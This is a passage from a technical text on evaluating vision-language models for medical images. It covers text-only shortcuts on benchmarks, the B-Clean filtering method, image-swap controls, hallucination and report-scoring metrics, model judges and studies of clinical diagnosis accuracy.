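These percentages are less alarming than they look, because the formula gives credit for luck. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly by reading the X-ray, and flips a coin when there is no X-ray. Its mirage score is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, although it uses every image it receives. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes/no questions in this study. Subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies fixes the problem:

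$$\frac{A_{\text{without}} - c}{A_{\text{with}} - c}$$

With this correction, the coin-flipper scores zero. The correction has a smaller but still substantial effect on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images with options from A to E. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without images (456 questions) and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%. If chance is taken as 20%, the corrected score is 57%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% correctly without images (335 questions) and 68.8% with them, and the correction lowers its score from 47% to 25%. GPT-5.1 could therefore get more than half of its above-chance accuracy from text, and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter.

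Those counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that in every case tested, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 percentage points with them. The counts come from a later part of the paper, so they may be from a separate run.

How much the image adds depends heavily on the material. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 4,751 questions from ten sources. The table gives average results, in percent, for seven of the sources.

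| Source | Correct without image | Correct with image | Declined without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12 | 89 | 43 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9 | 84 | 49 |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 34 | 88 | 23 |
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | 31 | 67 | 36 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57 | 60 | 0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 41 | 43 | 3 |

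Questions about scanned documents are hard to answer without the image because nobody can guess an invoice number, and most of these questions had no options to choose from. Questions about infographics are easier to answer from memory, perhaps because infographics tend to report public facts. An analyst who tests a model on a famous company's annual report may have the same problem, so an unpublished document would be a better choice.

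Some caution is warranted with the bottom two rows. The researchers limited most models to 128 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for reasoning, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images. In the Stanford study, models with more room to reason scored between 65.5% and 77.8% on MedXpertQA-MM with images, far above the 43% here. A model may need more tokens for reasoning to use a difficult image.

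Two similar-looking sets of medical cases can also differ in how much their answers depend on the images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on image questions from two medical journals. With images, GPT-5 scored higher on the *JAMA* questions (86.6%) than on the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) questions (80.9%). Without them, its *JAMA* score fell only to 82.9%, while its NEJM score fell to 67.6%.

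### Where the clues come from

Gu and colleagues also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options and often little more text than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing would score 20%, but without the images GPT-5 still answered 37.7% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1%. GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which is the better behaviour, and so scored 3.4%.

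Much of GPT-5's success without images seems to have come from clues in the wrong options. When the researchers replaced all four with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images fell to 20.0%, exactly chance. Exam writers often choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, and a model may have learned which of five related diseases is most likely to be the answer. It may also have memorised some questions, since many are online, and replacing the options would disrupt its recall of them too.

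Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score without images from 37.7% to 32.0%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on an answer's position. But the drop is ten answers out of 175, and with images the same shuffle raised the score by 4.6 points, which they attribute partly to random variation. The drop without images could be random too, although the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 also fell.

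A model trained to find such clues can score extremely well. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model it was compared with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. ReXVQA scores are therefore not a reliable measure of who reads X-rays best. The result is weaker evidence about the other models, which may not have used the same clues, and about the radiologists, who had not trained on 100,000 questions from the same dataset.

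Asadi and colleagues at Stanford gave GPT-5.1 three tests without images. They ran each test twice, once without mentioning that the images were missing and once with an instruction that said so and asked for a best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored higher without the instruction in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2. The team infers that a model that answers as if it has an image can use hidden patterns that it does not use when it is told to guess.

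That is possible, but the evidence comes from one model and one wording. The added sentence may have made GPT-5.1 more cautious. The prompts for both versions also named the test and demanded exactly one answer, and the researchers found that naming the test raised accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro. Many test designers screen out weak questions by asking a model to guess. Under either explanation, this will miss some questions that a model can answer from the text, so it is safer to run both versions and use the higher score as the baseline.

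### B-Clean and the problem of selection

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing tests. Every model in the comparison first answers all the questions without images. The tester then deletes each question that at least one model got right and compares the models on the remaining questions with images.

On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions correctly without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro 468 and Gemini 3 Pro 335. B-Clean removed the 802 questions that at least one of them had answered correctly this way, which left 240. On those 240, accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1, from 63.5% to 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. B-Clean cannot support the conclusion, in lecture notes from the University of Virginia, that the real visual understanding in current tests is "a fraction of what scores suggest".

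Luck alone deletes many questions. A random guesser gets one in five right when there are five options, so three independent guessers would delete

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

of the test, or about 508 of the 1,042 questions. Ahmed and colleagues found the same problem with five models. The rule flagged 61.0% of their multiple-choice questions, while five random guessers would have flagged 69.9%. (Real models can come in below chance because they sometimes decline.)

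The 802 deletions on MicroVQA exceed the 508 expected from luck, so the text helped. But the models seem to have got different questions right. If their correct answers had been unrelated, about 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did. With a fixed group of faulty questions, the models' correct answers would have overlapped more, leaving more survivors. More likely, each model ruled out some options on most questions and guessed among the rest. MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro do show the overlap that a fixed group of faulty questions would produce, with 514 and 428 survivors against about 354 and 251 expected if correct answers were unrelated.

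Selection also explains how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% of random choice. B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. If a model ignored the images and always repeated its earlier answer, it would score zero on them. More generally, let s be the share of surviving questions on which a model repeats its earlier answer, and a its accuracy on the others:

$$\text{score} = (1 - s) \times a$$

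A model that gets no information from the images, repeats 40% of its answers and picks at random for the rest would score 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. So 20% is the wrong baseline for GPT-5.1's 15.4%. A second run on the same 240 questions without images would give a fairer baseline.

The method also discards evidence that a model uses images. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the original questions correctly with images, including at least 185 that it had got wrong without them. Only 37 of those are among the 240 questions that remain. B-Clean deleted at least 148 others because a different model had answered them correctly without images. Some of the 185 may have been lucky guesses on the second try, but that is no more likely for the deleted questions than for the 37 that remain.

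Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean scores are relative and apply only to the models used for the cleaning. The ranking also depends on which models take part, since a question removed because of one model is removed for all. A simpler approach is to keep every question and report how much the image improves each model's score. If a filtered test is needed, one set of models can be used to select the questions and a different set can be tested on them, so that no model is tested on questions selected for its own mistakes.

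### Changing the image instead of removing it

None of these results shows that models never use images, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim this. Their own results suggest that models do use them. On the 428 MMMU-Pro questions that no model had answered correctly without the image, the three models scored between 67.1% and 72.8% with it. Gu and colleagues found even clearer evidence when they replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones. Adding the image, with nothing else changed, raised GPT-5's score on these questions from 20.0% to 90.9%.

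A model can use the image and still follow the text when the two conflict. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions*, tested 8 models on 1,090 medical cases and found that accuracy rose steadily as the text became more informative. When they added a misleading description of the patient, o3's accuracy fell from 84% to 28%. A test that removes the image from cases with helpful descriptions could miss this weakness, because the image and text would support the same answer.

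For 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that made a formerly wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as brittle reliance on learned pairings of pictures and answers. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, whereas these models followed the new image about half the time. The researchers also acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read.

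Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, added a control that makes image swaps easier to interpret. They asked yes/no questions about whether a finding was present, then replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The correct answer stayed the same in one version of the swap and reversed in the other. A model that reads X-rays should change its answer only when the correct answer reverses. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that each of five open models changed.

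| Model | New X-ray, same correct answer | New X-ray, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it reversed. The other three models clearly used the X-rays, but when the right answer reversed, they failed to change about half of the answers they had originally got right.

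Removing the image would have given much less clear evidence of whether the models use it. With no X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question, which is good behaviour but doesn't show how it uses an X-ray when it has one. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers, but much of that comes from the question format, since a model that mostly answers no will be right whenever the finding is absent. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the model barely needs the image.

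Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, while blacking out a patch of the same size at a matched position elsewhere in the chest changed 9.6%. For Qwen3-VL-32B the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%, so the evidence that its answers depended on the marked area is much weaker.

The same model can respond differently to blank images and wrong images. Ahmed and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image were valid for 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images from the same field and 23.7% of images from another field. A hospital is more likely to mix up two patients' X-rays than to submit a black square, so testers should include wrong images of the same type. They should also have people check a sample of the automatic scores.

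Documents and charts allow a more precise swap, because a tester can edit a single fact. In the lease, the tester could change only the rent on the scan, from £2,400 to £2,900, so the correct answer is known. If the model still answers £2,400, it may have misread the digit or taken the figure from somewhere else, such as a covering email. Asking again with an enlarged crop of the clause, and then without the email, would help to identify which error occurred.

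## Scoring errors in written answers and reports

If a tester changes the rent on a scanned lease and asks a model what the rent is, there is one right answer. A written report is harder to score because it may contain a dozen claims, some of them false, and may leave out something important. The tester has to decide what to ask the model for, what to compare its answer with, and who makes the comparison.

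### Questions, standards and judges

The simplest format is a yes/no question, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" A program can mark the answers, but a guesser will get about half of them right, and the test covers only the errors the tester thought to ask about. Guessing succeeds less often with multiple choice, although the wrong options can give away the answer, as they did in the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions. Free text is closest to what professionals use. The tester scores it claim by claim, so "there is a small effusion on the left" may count as three claims.

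Testers usually compare a model's radiology report with the one a radiologist wrote for the same scan. Hospitals have plenty of these reports, but they are incomplete. If the radiologist did not mention a healed rib fracture, a model that correctly reports it will lose marks. Experts can also draw boxes around the findings on the image, which lets testers check locations as well. An expert who looks at the image can judge any claim, but this is slow, and experts disagree. For scanned documents, testers often compare the model's output with the exact text, and the score can simply be the share of characters the model got wrong.

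The judge can be a person or another language model. Most large tests now use a model because it is too expensive to have radiologists read thousands of generated reports.

### Counting objects

CHAIR, a measure from 2018, scores captions of everyday photographs. It compares the objects in the caption with a list of the objects in the picture:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{objects mentioned that are not in the image}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

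One way to score hallucination in captions is to calculate the share of named objects that are absent from the image. A caption that names ten objects, two of them absent, scores 0.2. A second version gives the share of captions or sentences that name at least one absent object. Neither version penalises omissions, so a model can improve its score by naming fewer objects.

POPE (2023) replaced captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half of them about absent objects. It reports both accuracy and how often the model says yes, which exposes models that answer yes regardless of the image.

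Both measures check only whether an object is present. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) points out that this is too narrow for medicine, where a model can name the right organ but get its size, location or disease wrong. POPE has also become too easy. According to *FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), leading models have nearly reached the maximum score on POPE, and its public photographs may overlap with the models' training data.

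### A report scored by hand

Suppose a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray lists eight findings: a small left effusion, partial collapse at the base of the left lung, a clear right lung, a normal heart, no pneumothorax, a pacemaker, a healed rib fracture and mild wear in the spine. A model's report on the same X-ray contains ten claims.

| Claim in the model's report | Supported? | Reference finding covered |
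|---|---|---|
| There is a left pleural effusion | Yes | Effusion |
| The effusion is small | Yes | Effusion (already covered) |
| The base of the left lung has partly collapsed | Yes | Collapse |
| The right lung is clear | Yes | Right lung |
| The heart is normal in size | Yes | Heart |
| There is no pneumothorax | Yes | No pneumothorax |
| A pacemaker is in place | Yes | Pacemaker |
| The effusion has grown since the last X-ray | No | None |
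| There is mild wear in the left shoulder | No | None |
| There is a tumour in the upper left lung | No | None |

Precision is the share of the model's claims that the standard supports. Recall is the share of the reference findings that the model covered:

$$P = \frac{7}{10} = 0.70 \qquad R = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

Seven supported claims cover only six findings because two of them describe the same effusion. The model never mentions the rib fracture or the spine. F1 combines the two measures:

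$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.70 \times 0.75}{0.70 + 0.75} = 0.72$$

Inventions and misreadings lower precision, and omissions lower recall. F1 does not distinguish between these effects, since a report with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.70 would also score 0.72. Precision also depends on how the tester splits the text into claims. If the first two claims counted as one, precision for the same report would be six out of nine, or 0.67. Two precision figures are therefore comparable only if the testers split the text in the same way.

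### Automatic scores for reports

The oldest automatic scores count shared words. BLEU-2, which comes from machine translation, uses the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference (p₁) and the same share for pairs of neighbouring words (p₂):

$$\text{BLEU-2} = B\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

where B is a penalty for answers that are too short. Suppose the reference is "There is a small left pleural effusion". A model that writes "There is a small right pleural effusion" shares six of seven words and four of six pairs, so it scores 0.76 despite naming the wrong side. A model that writes "A little fluid surrounds the left lung" is right and scores zero, because it shares no pair of words with the reference.

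RadGraph F1 compares medical content instead. A program extracts entities from both reports, such as "effusion" and "left", along with the relations between them. With G for the items from the generated report and R for those from the reference, the basic calculation is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap R|}{|G| + |R|}$$

Scoring a report by the entities it mentions ignores filler words, but it depends on the program recognising the terms, and it gives a tumour no more weight than any other entity.

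GREEN uses a language model to compare the two reports. The model counts the findings that match and six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make, and a missing comparison. It also sorts the errors by whether they could affect a clinical decision. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, define the score as

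$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

and set it to zero if nothing matches. A long list of correctly reported normal findings can therefore dilute a serious error. With nine matched findings and one invented tumour, a report scores 0.90.

RadFact, which Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) introduced in *MAIRA-2*, is closest to the hand method. A language model checks whether the reference report supports each generated sentence (precision) and whether the generated report supports each reference sentence (recall). If both reports have boxes marking the findings, RadFact also checks locations. A sentence passes this check if at least half of its boxed area falls inside the boxes of the reference sentences that support it.

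The location check makes a large difference. On one set of X-rays with boxes, the reference supported more than 70% of the sentences from MAIRA-2, a radiology model from Microsoft. Among the sentences with boxes, only 33.5% were both supported and in the right place. On MIMIC-CXR, a widely used set of hospital X-rays, the reference supported 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences. Some of the other 47.1% may still be true, because the radiologist may have left out visible findings.

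Ostmeier and colleagues compared several scores with six radiologists' error counts for 200 pairs of reports. The rank correlation was 0.35 for BLEU, 0.56 for ROUGE-L (another word-overlap score) and 0.63 for GREEN. The paper gives two figures for RadGraph F1, 0.47 in the text and 0.57 in a table. If the higher figure is correct, RadGraph F1 did about as well as ROUGE-L, and its confidence interval overlapped GREEN's. Word overlap did better than the effusion example suggests, perhaps because radiologists tend to use stock phrases.

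Researchers still use GREEN to compare models. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) reports that one version of a model produced 253 more matched findings than another over 3,039 CT scans, about one extra per 12 scans, and describes this as clinically meaningful. The difference per scan is far smaller than the error Ostmeier and colleagues found when they tested GREEN on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports. Its count of matched findings was off by 3.6 per report on average, even after extra training on other types of scan. Random miscounts would largely cancel out over 3,039 scans, but a consistent bias towards one version's writing style would not.

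### Weighting errors by severity

Precision, recall and F1 would all stay the same if the invented tumour in the hand-scored report were an invented old scar instead. But the tumour could lead to more scans and a biopsy, while the scar would probably change nothing.

GREEN separates the two only roughly, because it counts all clinically significant errors equally. Suppose the false growth of the effusion is clinically significant, and the shoulder error and the two omissions are not. The report with the tumour has six matched findings and two significant errors, the tumour and the false growth, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. The report with the scar has six matched findings and one significant error, so it scores 6/7, or 0.86.

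The MediHall score has more levels. It comes with Med-HallMark, a 2024 medical test, and gives each sentence a value by type of error.

| Category | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Wrong organ, or disease invented on a normal image | 0.0 |
| Critical | Another kind of lesion invented on an abnormal image | 0.2 |
| Attribute | Wrong size, shape, number or location | 0.4 |
| Prompt-induced | Error caused by a confusing or false prompt | 0.6 |
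| Minor | Wrong type of scan | 0.8 |
| Correct | | 1.0 |

The score for a report is the average over its n sentences:

$$H_{\text{report}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j$$

MediHall's levels do not clearly separate the tumour from the scar. Both are lesions invented on an abnormal image, so a literal reading scores both at 0.2. The categories mostly describe the type of mistake, which is only a rough guide to the harm. Averaging also hides rare catastrophic errors, because nine correct sentences and one catastrophic one average 0.90, compared with 0.98 when the one error is minor.

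A more direct method is to ask clinicians how much harm each error could do. Suppose they give 10 points to an invented tumour, 3 to a false report that an effusion has grown, and 1 to each harmless error or omission. The report with the tumour then scores 16 and the one with the scar scores 7. The weights depend on judgement, so the clinicians should settle them before they see any model's results. Weights could also reflect how confident the model sounded, but inventing a tumour is still worse than inventing a scar, even if the model sounded less sure of the tumour.

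FineRadScore uses a language model to list the corrections a report needs and rate each from 1 to 4 for severity. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a public ranking of report-writing models, uses the highest rating as the score for the whole report. Correct sentences then can't offset a dangerous error as they could in an average, but a report with five dangerous errors scores the same as a report with one. For a hospital, the most useful figure may be the number of dangerous errors per hundred reports, alongside precision and recall.

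### When a model does the judging

Radiologists disagree about how many errors a report contains. In the data that Ostmeier and colleagues used, two radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 clinically significant errors per report. GREEN's judge, a small open model trained on GPT-4's assessments, differed from a radiologist by an average of 1.02. These averages are fairly close, but the results for single types of error were much worse. The judge matched the average radiologist's count of false findings in only 34% of reports, and GPT-4 did so in 32%. A judge like this may be accurate enough to rank models, but not to count the false findings in a particular report.

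The judge's instructions also affect how often it agrees with experts. Two radiologists chose the better of two reports for each of 100 X-rays, and Ostmeier and colleagues kept the cases where the radiologists agreed. When asked directly which report was better, GPT-4 agreed with the radiologists 23% of the time. When GPT-4 counted errors and matches and the GREEN formula picked the winner, agreement rose to 68%. Random choices would agree about half the time, so 23% suggests a systematic problem, such as too many ties or a bias toward a style that radiologists dislike. The sample was small, and the interval around the 68% runs from 55% to 79%, but the gap between the two methods is too large to be due to chance.

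Judges can also favour models from their own company, or reject a right answer because of its wording. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of simple tasks that Google researchers published in November 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, from a different company, then reviewed those marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. It did not review the answers Gemini had accepted, so it could not find wrong answers among them. The best model's error rate was about 2%, so even a few such mistakes would change it noticeably.

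Small judging errors matter most when hallucinations are rare. Let r be the true share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the judge catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$q = rs + (1 - r)f$$

If 2% of claims are false, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the true ones, the measured rate is 4.7%, more than double the real one. A tester who knows s and f can correct for this:

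$$r = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

To estimate s and f, experts need to label a sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include both claims the judge accepted and claims it rejected. At least two experts should label the same claims, because a judge cannot be expected to agree with experts more than they agree with each other.

Simple percentage agreement is a poor summary of such a check. If 2% of claims are false, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

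$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

When Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 4 Carbon repeat Claude's sorting of errors by cause, the two models agreed on 84% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a judge that accepts everything gets a zero. The result shows that the categories are fairly stable, but both judges are models and could make the same mistakes, and people only spot-checked the labels.

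### How few cases make a low rate uncertain

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 50 reports and finds no invented tumours. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n reports is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a model invents a tumour in 2% of its reports, a sample of 50 will contain no invented tumours 36% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a hospital would need to check about 300 reports and find no invented tumours.

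An error rate based on only a few observed errors is imprecise. Two errors in 100 reports give a rate of 2%, with a standard 95% interval from 0.6% to 7.0%. Twenty errors in 1,000 reports give the same rate, but the interval narrows to 1.3% to 3.1%. These intervals assume that cases are independent, which 1,000 claims taken from 50 reports are not, since a model that misjudges one image may make several false claims about it. Treating each report or patient as one case is safer.

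### Simple tasks, asked repeatedly

A model that reads a scan correctly once may fail on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* measures this with 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group contains one question and three close variants, such as counting different objects in a similar picture. The models answered each question six times. For a question answered correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

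$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

The consistency score multiplies this figure across the four questions in a group. Suppose a model always answers three of them correctly and gets the fourth right five times out of six. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its consistency score is 5/15, or 33%.

The five most consistent of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their consistency averaged 86%. The table gives percentages for these five and the best Claude model. The last column shows consistency on the "vision" questions, which include counting, colours, charts and reading text in images.

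| Model | Right on one try | Consistency, all questions | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 |

GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of groups. If its errors were spread at random, that figure would be only about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It is higher because the model mostly fails the same questions every time, so asking it again will catch few of its mistakes. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions they always failed and half from answers that varied between tries.

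Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, partly because 58% of the questions include an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

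The test probably makes the models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, below the best models' accuracy on the full set. Nobody measured how consistently people would answer the same question 16 times.

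### Details that contradict expectation

FREAK tests whether a model reports an unusual detail in a picture or what would normally be there. Yin and colleagues generated realistic pictures and then edited one detail in each, such as swapping the red and green lamps of a traffic light. FREAK has 1,799 questions, and its scoring separates wrong answers that match common sense from other mistakes. The hallucination rate is the share of all answers that are wrong but match common sense.

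Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 45.5% correct and a hallucination rate of 40.3%, so roughly three-quarters of its errors were the common-sense answer. Claude Sonnet 4 got 29.9% correct, with a hallucination rate of 55.6%. A hundred students averaged 86.7% correct and gave the common-sense answer 7.0% of the time. Counting was especially hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 24.0% of the counting questions right, although more than nine in ten involved fewer than six items. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and far stronger ones have appeared since.

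For some questions, Yin and colleagues also tested the unedited pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 90.3% on those and 36.3% on the edited versions. The usual answer is right for unedited pictures, so the 90.3% is weak evidence that the model sees the details. On questions the model got wrong, the correct option gained more probability than the other options when the edited picture replaced the unedited one. Some information about the unusual detail apparently reached the language model but was too weak to overcome its language prior.

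### Scoring each step of a diagnosis

A single score for a diagnosis does not show where the model went wrong. *Med-StepBench* (May 2026) divides the reading of cancer scans into four steps: recognising the part of the body, finding a lesion, describing it and reaching a diagnosis. The scans are PET/CT, which comb

ines images of metabolic activity and anatomy. At each step, the model is given a scan with a true or false statement and must classify whether they match. A false statement might place kidneys in the neck or give a lesion the wrong size.

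The test has more than a million pairs of images and statements, but 97% of them belong to the first and easiest step. The table gives F1 for detecting false statements in English. The last row shows the score a model would get by calling every statement false, calculated from the share of false statements in the whole dataset.

| Model | Body part | Lesion | Description | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
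| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| MedM-VL 3D (medical) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Calls everything false | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o and the Gemini models clearly recognise body parts. On the later steps they do little better than the baseline in the last row, and on lesions they do worse. Compared with this baseline, an F1 of 0.72 is not a strong score. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers may have tested the models on samples with a different share of false statements.

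The same problem affects a finding about persuasive explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 96% of false statements presented without an explanation, but only 74% when a clinician's explanation accompanied them. Precision was low in both cases, at 0.50 without an explanation and 0.47 with one. If half of the statements were false, the model rejected true and false ones almost equally often when there was no explanation. The explanations did make it accept more statements, which the paper interprets as plausible text overriding the image. But there was little correct reading of the image to override.

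How the tester presents the scan also affects the score. Radiologists usually look at the PET image laid over the CT image. Giving the models this overlay instead of two separate images raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 for body parts from 0.81 to 0.98 and a small Qwen model's F1 for describing lesions from 0.20 to 0.62.

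## Testing models on clinical images

Laying a PET image over a CT image raised models' scores on cancer scans, so a test result depends partly on how the tester presents the scan. Most models cannot examine medical images the way a doctor does. An X-ray is a single flat picture, but CT and MRI produce stacks of slices, often hundreds of them, which a radiologist scrolls through. Endoscopy produces colour video from a camera inside the gut or airways. Pathologists examine tissue slides, and a digital scan of one slide can contain billions of pixels. To fit such material into a model, a tester usually picks one slice, one frame or one small area. By then the tester has already found the abnormality, which is a large part of the diagnosis.

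Chest X-rays mostly avoid this problem, and hospitals have released large public sets of them with the radiologists' reports. Chest X-rays therefore dominate the research, and results on them may not carry over to MRI or pathology.

Testers mainly ask models either to answer a question about an image, such as what the most likely diagnosis is, or to draft the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. A report leaves more room for error because the model chooses what to mention and can comment on things the image cannot show.

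### Diagnosis from a single image

In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on 180 images from a German university hospital, 60 each from X-ray, CT and MRI. Two radiologists chose the image from each examination that most clearly showed the disease. Each model interpreted every image twice, in separate sessions. The first prompt asked only for the most likely diagnosis. The second also gave the type of scan and the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and asked which finding had led to the diagnosis.

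Two radiologists recorded a hallucination if a response described a finding absent from the image, or misnamed the type of scan or the body part. The percentages in the table are out of the 180 images.

| Model | Correct, image only | Correct, with clinical information | Hallucinated, image only | Hallucinated, with clinical information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 22 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13 | 33 | 84 | 61 |
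| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 12 | 27 | 84 | 73 |
| Google Vision AI | 9 | 23 | 87 | 72 |
| Perplexity AI | 10 | 19 | 87 | 79 |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 2 | 19 | 82 | 65 |
| LLaVA | 6 | 11 | 86 | 79 |

Nearly all the hallucinations were invented findings. For example, ChatGPT-4o reported a compression fracture on a normal CT image of the spine. Mistakes about the type of scan or the body part, such as when the same model mistook a knee for an elbow, were much rarer and are easier for a doctor to notice.

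The researchers used these models between December 2024 and March 2025, so the figures describe systems far behind the current best. They cite a radiology board examination on which the later Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0%, above the human average of 72.9%. That examination was much more structured than an open-ended request for a diagnosis, so the newer model explains only part of the gap in scores. No radiologist attempted the 180 single images, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the missing slices.

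Clinical information raised the number of correct diagnoses from 134 to 302 out of 1,260, a net gain of 168. Because it also turned some right answers wrong, it must have corrected more than 168 answers, but no more than 302, the total correct in the second round. So between 15% and 27% of the 1,126 answers that had been wrong became right.

This gain is poor evidence that the models read the images better. Many responses named the patient's symptoms, age or sex as the reason for the diagnosis, even when that information was vague. LLaVA-Med's correct answers rose from 4 to 34, which suggests it got most of the 34 from the text.

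The same doubt applies to the fall in hallucinations, from 81.4% to 67.4% of responses. A model that guesses the right disease from the complaint can describe the usual findings for that disease, which will often be present. The second prompt also named the type of scan, which probably explains some of the fall in misidentified scans and body parts, from 6.8% to 2.5%.

Invented findings usually sounded reasonable. Radiologists judged that the findings Gemini 2.0 described were consistent with its diagnosis in 172 of 180 cases, whether or not those findings were in the image. When given clinical information, the model hallucinated in 78 of 180 cases. If both counts refer to the same responses, as the prompts suggest, at least 70 contained a hallucination but still matched the diagnosis. A doctor who checks only whether the explanation makes sense would accept those responses.

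### Describing endoscopy images

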